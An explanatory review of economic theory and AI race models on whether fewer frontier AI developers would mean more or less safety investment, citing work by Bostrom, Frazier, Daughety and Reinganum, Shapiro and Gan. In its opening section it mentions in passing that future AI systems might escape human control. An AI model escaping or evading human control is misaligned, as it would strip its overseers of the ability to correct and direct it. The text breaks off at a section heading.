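# Does market concentration raise or lower safety investment? Evidence from industry and its bearing on frontier AI

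## The claim that fewer AI developers would be safer, and the terms needed to test it

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Economists usually study its effect on prices, but some have also studied whether it affects safety. They have asked, for example, whether an airline, drug maker or carmaker takes more care when it has many rivals, a few, or none.

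The same question now divides people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). Only a few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Many researchers, and the companies themselves, warn that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that later systems might escape human control. Several developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any cognitive task a person can do. Some people think the world would be safer with fewer frontier developers, or only one, while others think the danger is having too few rivals.

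### The case for fewer developers

Safety work takes time, so a developer that does it may fall behind in a race, meaning competition where whoever finishes first gains much more than those who come later. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives an example. Suppose a developer has a system that otherwise works but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. If the developer has a year's lead, it can take those six months and still be ahead. If rivals are a few weeks behind, taking the time means giving up the lead to a developer that may be less careful. The same reasoning applies when safety reduces performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large enough lead can choose the safe version and stay ahead.

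Bostrom also argued that a larger pool of developers near the frontier is more likely to contain at least one who will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 10 percent with one developer, 34 percent with four and 65 percent with ten. In formal race models, such as the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), extra teams can also increase the danger.

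A firm without close rivals can also charge well above its costs, which leaves it money to spend on safety. Wioletta Dziuda, who wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mattias Polborn, reasons similarly in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. She suggests that governments could "limit the number of competitors and then offer support", so that the remaining firms can pursue both safety and new capability.

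A small group is also easier to supervise and to bring to an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this idea much further in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that competition could push every laboratory to race through the most dangerous period, and that Western laboratories would have to coordinate if they wanted to use part of their lead to work on safety. He expected them to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a project under government direction by about 2027 or 2028. This was chiefly a forecast, and he worried at least as much about spies stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as about racing. He also did not want a private chief executive in sole command. The record of private monopolies is therefore only partly relevant to his proposal.

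Other supporters attach conditions. A note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concludes that a single international AGI project would be feasible and desirable. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Korinek and Vipra favor competition for now but allow that governments may have to give up some of it if AI comes to pose serious safety risks.

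### The case for more rivals

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that competition encourages safety. If two companies sell models of similar ability and one model is demonstrably safer, corporate buyers will tend to choose it, and the careless company will lose sales. A dominant company has no comparable rival for its customers to switch to. Frazier's example is Western Union, which absorbed its young competitors in the American telegraph business and then, on his account, put profit ahead of maintaining its network. A ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States when a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England. He also expects an industry with few companies to capture its regulator, so that officials protect the companies they oversee.

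The telegraph case is weak evidence about safety because it concerns high prices and poor maintenance rather than accidents. Frazier's mechanism also works only where buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, as he acknowledges. He concedes that having many laboratories at the frontier may make the worst outcomes, including loss of control, more likely. He accepts that risk because he regards stagnation under a few companies as certain, but the histories of telegraphs and drugs do not strongly support such certainty.

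A dominant developer might also find it easier to hide a hazard, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). With a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and the project would have no reason to compete on safety. Its designers could include checks and balances, but its leaders could later drop them because the project wouldn't need them to survive. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that one Western project would end the race, since China might speed up in response. They tentatively oppose centralizing, mostly because they fear concentrated power, and stress their uncertainty.

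Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, equates safety with error correction. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he credits the progress of medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to improve their tools for alignment, the work of making a model do what its developers intend.

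Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts parts of both cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he described a "Race to the Top" that works against it. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defenses against carelessly built ones. If he is right, one reckless developer in ten might not be enough to cause a disaster, and the arithmetic above overstates the danger of having many developers.

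Amodei wants the existing AI companies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. He does not ask for fewer companies, and he is uneasy about the concentration of power in the industry, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support for a slower pace. Readers may discount Amodei's testimony because he runs a leading company, particularly when he says that the Race to the Top works best for the leader. But his proposal would reduce racing without changing the number of companies, which a single word like "concentration" cannot describe.

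### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. With shares in percent, it runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly, a market with one seller. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest firms then merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400.

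A merger always adds twice the product of the two firms' shares to the index, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Because squaring gives large firms extra weight, a merger of the two largest would have added 2,400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, so 3,000 corresponds to about three and a third firms.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, depends on how the market is defined and which companies are counted as one. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier draft of their paper, reported that OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI in 2023, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,470. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and if the two are counted as one supplier with 69 percent, the index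 rises to 4,810. The lower figure describes the sellers a customer could choose among, while the higher one is a better guide to how many laboratories' mistakes could reach that customer.

The effect of competition on safety also depends on which market is considered. Many companies build products on a model they buy from another company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition among these downstream firms generally raises their safety investment, while the provider of the underlying model may invest too little.

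### Number, share, rivalry and profit

Four firms with equal shares give a concentration index of 2,500, while one firm with 85 percent and three with 5 percent each give 7,300. The index doesn't measure how hard the firms compete or how much they earn. Economists call a market with two sellers a duopoly, and one with a few sellers whose choices affect one another an oligopoly. Firms in an oligopoly may barely compete, or they may fight a price war.

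The AI market was both concentrated and fiercely competitive when Korinek and Vipra surveyed it in November 2024. A handful of companies led it, and OpenAI was well ahead in users and revenue. Yet when users compared answers, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than twenty months, and many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Musk's xAI had gone from its founding to third place in seventeen months.

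The case for fewer developers assumes that a smaller number would mean weaker rivalry and therefore less racing, but two closely matched companies may well race harder than ten whose progress is spread over several years. The prediction that safety would get more money depends on the remaining companies earning more and their managers choosing to spend the surplus on safety. The opposing case has a similar gap, because a market can have many sellers and still give buyers little real choice if switching is hard. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can cause premature deployment but can also make firms wait to learn from a rival's experiments.

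### Safety investment, safety outcomes and the people harmed

Safety investment is the money, time or performance that a firm gives up to reduce the chance or size of harm. A safety outcome is the harm that occurs, such as accidents, deaths or defects. Competition affects how much firms invest in safety, but researchers can usually count only outcomes, which are an unreliable measure of investment. An airline may spend more on maintenance and still have more crashes because it flies more often or to more dangerous airports.

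In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The delay is plainly an investment in safety, but nobody can yet observe what harm it prevented, if any. Investment is also hard to measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is difficult to separate from improvements in product quality. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts improves both safety and quality.

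The effect of competition on safety also depends on who is harmed. Customers who have a bad experience can switch to another firm, if there is one, but bystanders were never buying from the firm. Economists call harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality, and a firm ignores it unless something, usually the law, forces the firm to account for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers invest too little in preventing them, and competition sharpens the tradeoff between speed and safety.

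*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a related distinction between ordinary accidents and catastrophes. It argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. Competition should induce much less investment in preventing rare and highly uncertain catastrophes, because that work gives a company no reliable advantage over its rivals.

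Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from this difference in harms. Frazier is thinking of buyers who protect themselves by comparing two models, while Bostrom is thinking of a careless developer who endangers people who bought nothing. Both could be right, in which case evidence that competition reduces product defects would not address Bostrom's worry. But a monopoly does not remove the externality, because a sole developer that expects to bear little of the losses from a catastrophe has little commercial reason to prevent one, however much time and money it has.

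### The frontier market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models at the end of 2026. At least one part of the market, consumer AI services, is highly concentrated by sales. In January Frazier put OpenAI's share of it at about 60 percent, which alone contributes 3,600 points to the HHI. The companies are close together in capability, however. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

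The number of leaders could still shrink. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and Korinek and Vipra explain why a market of a given size can support fewer companies as such costs rise. They add that a laboratory with better AI can use it to build the next model faster, extending its lead. Growth in demand has the opposite effect, because a larger market can pay for more developers.

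Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, add to the competition. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the clear leader, in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had built models that surpassed it, and several of those models were free to download. A merger among the American leaders would leave such followers in place. If merging did not make the company faster, its lead over Chinese models would, by Amodei's estimate, rarely exceed 6 to 12 months, compared with the six months that the control work took in Bostrom's example.

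## How monopoly, oligopoly and competition affect safety in economic theory

In the standard economic model of product safety, market concentration has no effect on safety. A monopolist, one of two sellers and one of a hundred sellers all choose the socially optimal level. Few real markets meet all the model's assumptions, but it is a useful starting point because market structure can affect safety only where one of those assumptions fails.

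### Why the number of firms might not matter

*Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the standard model. A firm chooses a level of safety, x. Each unit costs c(x) to make, which rises with safety, and causes an expected harm of h(x), which falls with safety. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, so it bears h(x) directly. If the firm is not liable, buyers who understand the risk will pay h(x) less for the product. Either way, each unit costs the firm c(x) + h(x), and the firm earns most by choosing the x that minimizes this sum.

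Suppose a power saw costs $50 to make and causes $10 of expected harm. A guard adds $3 to the cost and reduces the expected harm to $4. A second guard adds another $3 and reduces the harm to $2. Cost and expected harm together come to $60 with no guard, $57 with one and $58 with two, so the firm fits one guard. The number of saws it sells doesn't affect this choice, so a monopolist will charge more and sell fewer saws than competing firms would, but its saws will be just as safe. Daughety and Reinganum point out that if this were generally true, competition authorities could ignore safety, and courts hearing accident cases could ignore competition.

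The result assumes that buyers know the risk and all value a safer product equally. It also assumes that the cost of safety and the expected harm both rise in proportion to sales, and that either everyone harmed is a customer or the firm compensates the victims in full. Later models drop these assumptions, usually one at a time, and their conclusions about competition depend on which one they drop.

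### Buyers who value safety differently

Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) studies a monopolist that charges one price to customers who differ in how much they care about quality. If the firm improves the product and wants to sell the same number of units, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the customer who was only just willing to buy. The benefit to society depends instead on what the improvement is worth to the average buyer.

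If a safety feature costs $20 per unit and is worth $30 to the average buyer but only $10 to the marginal one, the monopolist leaves it out, even though its customers would gain more than the feature costs. If the values are reversed, the monopolist adds the feature even though it costs more than customers gain. Either case could arise with safety. An airline's marginal passenger may be someone short of money who would accept more risk for a cheaper ticket, or a nervous flyer who nearly took the train. The price reflects only the marginal buyer's valuation, so a regulator who wanted to correct the error would have to learn the average valuation some other way.

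When every buyer faces the same expected harm, the marginal and average valuations are equal and the standard result holds. When expected harm varies between buyers, rivals can serve different customers. *The Influence of Product Liability* (2015), by Baumann, Friehe and Rasch, models two firms whose customers would suffer different amounts of harm from an accident. One firm sells a cheaper, riskier product and the other a safer, more expensive one. Average safety in such a market is a poor guide to the danger any particular buyer faces.

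### Safety as an up-front cost

A carmaker has to design and test an airbag before it sells any car containing one, and this costs the same whether it sells a thousand cars or a million. Daughety and Reinganum model products like this in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (2006). In their model, each firm first pays for a level of safety, then sees what its rivals have chosen and decides how much to produce.

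In this model, adding firms always makes each firm's product less safe, mainly because each firm sells less. A $10 million design change that prevents $1 of harm per unit pays for itself if the firm will sell 20 million units, but not if it will sell 5 million.

Competition also gives firms a reason to invest that a monopolist lacks. A firm with a safer product can profitably sell more of it, and its rivals respond by producing less. Economists call this business stealing because the firm gains at its rivals' expense and the industry as a whole does not gain.

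Suppose the products of n firms are perfect substitutes apart from their safety. Each firm's output is then proportional to 1/(n + 1), and business stealing multiplies the return to safety by 2n/(n + 1), so the return to a small increase in safety is proportional to 2n/(n + 1)². The table below gives this figure with and without business stealing. Its last column gives the equivalent figure, (n + 2)/(n + 1)², for a planner who can set safety standards in the joint interest of buyers and firms but cannot control how much the firms sell.

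| Number of firms | Return without business stealing | Return with business stealing | Return to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

These are returns to extra safety from a given starting level, and a firm chooses less safety when the return is lower. Business stealing slows the decline but does not reverse it.

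The level of safety the planner would choose falls even faster as firms are added, because each firm pays for its own design work and spreads the cost over fewer units. A monopolist therefore sells the safest product but still provides less safety than the planner would choose. Four firms sell less safe products but provide more safety than the planner would choose for a four-firm market, because part of what they spend only moves customers from one firm to another. This planner counts only harm to buyers, so the finding that four firms provide too much safety would not carry over to a product that endangers bystanders.

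Safety per product and total safety spending can also move in opposite directions. If four competing firms each spent a third of what a monopolist would, together they would spend a third more than the monopolist, but each of their products would be less safe than the monopolist's. Total industry spending can therefore be a misleading measure of how competition affects product safety.

Competition can also increase because products become closer substitutes while the number of firms stays the same. Daughety and Reinganum found that this first lowers safety and then raises it slightly, but never back to the monopolist's level. When products are very different, making them slightly more alike reduces each firm's sales and gives it little chance to take customers from rivals. Once products are close substitutes, the chance to take customers outweighs the lost sales. With two firms, the return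 in their formula starts at 0.50 for unrelated products, falls to 0.42 and recovers to 0.44 for perfect substitutes. With four, it falls from 0.50 to 0.31 and recovers only to 0.32.

*Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) models firms that choose both how novel and how safe to make a product. In the model, novelty and safety both fall as the number of firms grows, but neither consistently rises or falls as the products become closer substitutes.

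Business stealing works only if rivals can see how safe a product is before they decide how much to make. *Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) models firms that choose safety and output at the same time, so no firm can react to another's safety. In this case, the return on safety investment falls from 0.50 with one firm to 0.20 with four, as in the table's first column of figures. A merger raises safety at every remaining firm because each sells more.

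Price competition weakens the incentive to invest in safety in a different way. In Daughety and Reinganum's main model, firms choose quantities, but they also considered firms that set prices. When firms set prices, a safer product leads rivals to cut their prices, which makes safety less profitable and underinvestment more likely.

This is the best theoretical support for the view that fewer firms would be safer, and it has some relevance to AI because a developer pays once to train and test a model, however many people use it. But the economic model holds the number of customers fixed. Each firm's safety rises with the size of the market, so in a fast-growing industry every firm may invest more even as new rivals arrive. The firms in these economic models also compete in the same market year after year, whereas a race for a single prize creates different incentives.

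### Harm that builds up with use

In the standard model, doubling consumption doubles the expected harm, but Daughety and Reinganum's 2016 chapter also covers products for which doubling consumption more than doubles the expected harm. If the harm from a dish at a buffet grows with the square of the amount eaten, four portions of one dish do 16 units of harm, while one portion of each of four dishes does 4 in total. When such a market has more firms, each takes less care, but customers spread their consumption over more sources of risk.

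Variety gives no such protection when every product adds to the same danger. For example, several kinds of fish contain mercury, and four portions do 16 units of harm whichever fish they come from. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that if production also has fixed costs, society would do better to allow a monopoly and either regulate its price or subsidize its output.

Liability rules also affect safety in these markets, although they make no difference in the standard model. When firms aren't liable for harm, a buyer deciding how much to consume treats every portion as if it were as harmful as the last and most dangerous one. In the buffet model, this leads firms to provide more safety than would be best, while firms under strict liability provide less.

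### Reputation when buyers cannot see safety

The firms described so far had customers who could judge the risk before they bought. Often, though, buyers learn how safe a product is only afterwards, if at all. A firm can then cut corners and keep charging the price of a safe product until buyers notice. The prospect of losing future business may stop it.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing future sales is enough to stop a firm from cheating on quality. They assumed that managers care only about money, that no court enforces promises about quality, and that once a firm cheats one customer, all customers learn of it and stop buying from it. At the perfectly competitive price, which just covers the cost of a good product, a firm earns no profit on honest sales and so has nothing to lose by cheating.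 Every firm therefore sells the worst product it can pass off as good, and buyers, expecting this, refuse to pay for anything better. Firms keep quality high only if the price exceeds cost by enough that the future profits they would lose outweigh the one-time gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analyzed the margin that buyers must pay. The working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the formula

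p = c + r(c − c₀),

where c is the cost of the good product, c₀ the cost of the worst version the firm could sell in its place, and r the interest rate over the time buyers need to discover the switch. Suppose the good version costs $100 to make, the bad one $60, and buyers discover a switch after one year, with interest at 5 percent. The price must then be $102. At that price an honest firm earns $2 this year and every later year, which is worth $42 today. A cheat earns $102 − $60 = $42 once and then loses its customers, so cheating gains it nothing.

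The margin has to be much larger when bad quality is hard to detect, and Shapiro's example is a safety feature. If buyers needed ten years to discover the switch to lower quality, the premium would rise from $2 to about $25. If the switch had only a 1 percent chance of being discovered each year, the premium would be $200, twice the cost of making the product. Few firms earn such margins. Reputation can therefore help prevent frequent, visible failures a good deal but rare ones very little, even in a market with few sellers.

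Firms can earn high margins without market concentration, so a monopoly's higher margins do not by themselves show that it protects buyers better. In Shapiro's model, many firms earn the premium and any firm may enter. A newcomer must first sell good products at the price of bad ones, and the later premiums only make up for that early loss. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) explains why competition does not eliminate the premium. Customers would not buy from a firm that cut its price because they know it would then gain more from selling bad products than good ones.

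A monopolist may have plenty of profit at stake but little risk of losing it, because its customers can punish it only by giving up the product altogether. Frazier makes a similar point about dominant companies. But market power may help reputation in some ways. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, shows that a firm can use its reputation for one product to vouch for another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality.

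Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, add reputation to a model of oligopoly. As products become closer substitutes, a good reputation is worth less to a firm because, as their 2015 working paper explains, prices fall and leave less profit to protect. Daughety and Reinganum found the opposite among close substitutes, and the difference comes from what buyers can see. When safety is visible, close rivalry brings the safer firm extra customers, but when it is hidden, the same rivalry shrinks the profit margins that gave firms a reason to make their products safe.

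Adding more firms has a less certain effect. It reduces the value of a reputation, but it can also raise or lower the amount a firm saves by cutting back on safety.

Sometimes buyers can't tell which firm is at fault. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Baniak, Grajzl and Guse in which customers know only the average safety of the industry. A firm that makes its product safer then shares the reputational benefit with all its rivals, so without liability every firm invests too little in safety. A monopolist would not have this problem because it would have no rivals to share the benefit with.

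In most reputation models, no firm cheats, because the margin is always just large enough to prevent it. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) adds unexpected cost increases, which lead some firms that have paid to build a good reputation to sell bad products. In Shapiro's model, a minimum standard always makes good products cheaper. If a standard raised the cost of the worst legal product from $60 to $80, the premium in the example above would fall from $2 to $1. Panzar and Savage found that when some firms cheat, a standard may raise or lower the price of good products.

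### Liability and victims who are not customers

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the case for making firms pay for harm to their customers is weak for a wide range of products, partly because a firm with a dangerous product would lose sales anyway. Daughety and Reinganum reply that this argument depends heavily on customers being able to see how safe each product is. If they can't, a firm that faces no liability and has no reputation to lose will spend nothing on safety.

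The best level of liability can then depend on the number of firms. In a model by Baumann and Friehe, which Daughety and Reinganum also describe, neither buyers nor rivals can observe safety, so firms underinvest in it. To correct this, courts should set damages at 1 + 1/(n + 1) times the harm, where n is the number of firms. A monopolist would pay 50 percent more than the harm, and each of four firms would pay 20 percent more. Chen and Hua find instead that, as firms enter, the best level of liability may rise over one range and fall over another. But it always rises as products become closer substitutes, because liability has to replace the incentive that reputation no longer provides.

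When buyers underestimate a danger, strict liability makes firms choose the right level of safety, but it also raises the price of a product that firms with market power already sell too little of. According to Daughety and Reinganum, Polinsky and Rogerson argued in 1983 that a weaker liability rule might therefore be better, because buyers unaware of the full risk would buy more. This is true only if the benefit of the extra sales outweighs any loss of safety.

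Liability can also change the number of firms. Cosnita-Langlais and colleagues find that, compared with no liability, strict liability makes mergers more attractive when buyers underestimate a product's danger and less attractive when they overestimate it. If a study finds that safety differs between concentrated and competitive industries, differences in liability law may therefore explain both the safety and the concentration.

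None of this protects bystanders, because their losses do not lower the price a product can fetch. Daughety and Reinganum's 2006 paper gives the example of a filling station's underground fuel tank. Thicker walls and better seals would do little for motorists but a great deal for neighbors whose water a leak could contaminate. The paper shows that firms always provide too little safety if bystanders bear uncompensated losses and safety costs little up front, regardless of the number of firms or how similar their products are.

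Making firms pay for harm to bystanders usually helps, if they have the money, but it can backfire. The paper's example is Halcion, a sleeping pill that critics blamed for rare paranoid reactions that sometimes ended in homicide. Suppose the maker can reduce the pill's ordinary side effects but not the paranoid reactions. A pill with fewer side effects would sell better, and the extra sales would bring more claims from bystanders. Greater liability to bystanders may then lead the firm to sell fewer pills and make them less safe for its own customers.

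Harm to bystanders also weakens the usual objection to monopoly, that a monopolist sells too little. If each sale endangers bystanders, selling less may be an advantage. For a similar reason, Charreire and Langlais (2020), in *Should environment be a concern for competition policy*, consider whether competition authorities should depart from their normal policy when a few firms jointly damage the environment.

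### What each condition predicts

| Condition | Effect of more competition on the safety of each product | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers see the risk, and the costs of safety and harm are proportional to sales | None | Daughety and Reinganum (2016) |
| Buyers value safety differently | Uncertain: a monopolist may provide too much or too little | Spence |
| Safety is an up-front cost, and more firms enter | Lower | Daughety and Reinganum (2006); Lin and Zhang |
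| Safety is an up-front cost, and products become closer substitutes | Lower at first, then slightly higher | Daughety and Reinganum (2006) |
| Harm builds up separately for each product, and more firms enter | Lower, but buyers spread their risk | Daughety and Reinganum (2016) |
| Buyers cannot see safety, and products become closer substitutes | Lower, unless liability rises to compensate | Chen and Hua |
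| Buyers cannot see safety, and more firms enter | Uncertain: reputation is worth less, but the saving from cutting corners also changes | Chen and Hua |
| Safety is an up-front cost, bystanders bear uncompensated losses, and more firms enter | Lower, and if safety is cheap, too low with any number of firms | Daughety and Reinganum (2006) |

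## Models and experiments on racing to build a dangerous technology

In race models, developers compete for one large prize, usually for being first to build AGI. Cutting corners on safety makes a developer faster, but a failure hurts every developer. In most of these models, extra developers increase the danger, but the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how an extra developer changes the race.

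### The original model, and when more teams reduce the risk

The formal study of AI races began with a model that Armstrong and colleagues first published as a technical report in 2013. Each of n teams has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Capability varies at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

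If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. But reducing precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount regardless of the number of teams.

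Extra teams also increase the danger when every team knows how capable the others are, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In the latter case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the formulas give a 56 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 72 percent with five. With μ = 6, the figures are 2.1 percent and 0.5 percent. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5 percent.

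### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

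A sole developer gains from speed only by reaching AGI earlier, while a developer with rivals also increases its chance of winning at their expense. This is business stealing again, but here it rewards speed instead of visible safety.

The model also has a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's school of public policy that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

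Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. Letting a rival win is worth −90, because the firm faces the same danger with no chance of the gain. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, each would rather build it first. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. A rule that binds every company relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

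The critical size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk of doom in a concentrated industry.

An additional competitor can also make the race safer if it is cautious. In the model, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can lead private firms to take more care, as can a private rival that convincingly commits to moving slowly. Both results depend on who the competitors are as well as how many there are.

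### How risk changes from one lab to four

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much the number of labs might matter. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

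Moving slowly gives safety research more time to make each new level of capability less dangerous. It also means spending longer exposed to the danger. Gan measures the net benefit by the hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe threatens, added up over the whole period. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce this total by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the racing hurdle:

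Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much less a payoff is worth for each month's wait. κ is the effect of a month's lead on a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. π is the prize's share of the labs' total value at the end of the race.

The first term grows with N because one lab's delay slows only one of the N sources of danger. If three labs are equally dangerous, a month's delay by one removes a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove, but that lab bears the full loss from its own delay. The second term arises because a lab that gets ahead raises its odds of winning the prize by lowering those of its N − 1 rivals, without making the prize any bigger.

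Gan sets r at 0.25 percent and κ at 7.5 percent a month, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it, so π is 3/(3 + N). For three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. The table gives Gan's results for two, three and four labs. Its first row applies the same formula to a single lab, which behaves exactly as several labs would under a binding rule that maximized their joint value.

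| Number of labs | Racing hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The chance of catastrophe falls most when the number of labs drops from two to one. That step lowers it by 47 percentage points, compared with 22 for going from three labs to two and 6 for going from four to three. On these figures, a merger that left two or three labs racing would reduce the risk much less than a monopoly or a rule binding all the labs.

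But Gan assumed the model's inputs, including the 75 percent risk with three labs, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how risk might change as the number of labs moves away from three, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous three labs are. When Gan instead assumed a 25 percent risk with three labs, a common rule reduced it to 3.8 percent.

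The benefit of delay is an assumption too. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor a monopolist would do it. The model also cannot reproduce a race at the assumed speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

The sole lab almost stops capability research because a catastrophe would destroy everything it has and because it is patient, discounting the future at only 3 percent a year. It would slow down less if it were less patient or thought the danger was smaller. Although it is very careful, it still ignores losses to outsiders.

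In Gan's model, three labs differ in speed but devote the same share to safety research. When Gan raised that share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raced harder, using 75 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75 to 54 percent. Removing one lab would lower it by about as much.

### Changing what an extra lab adds

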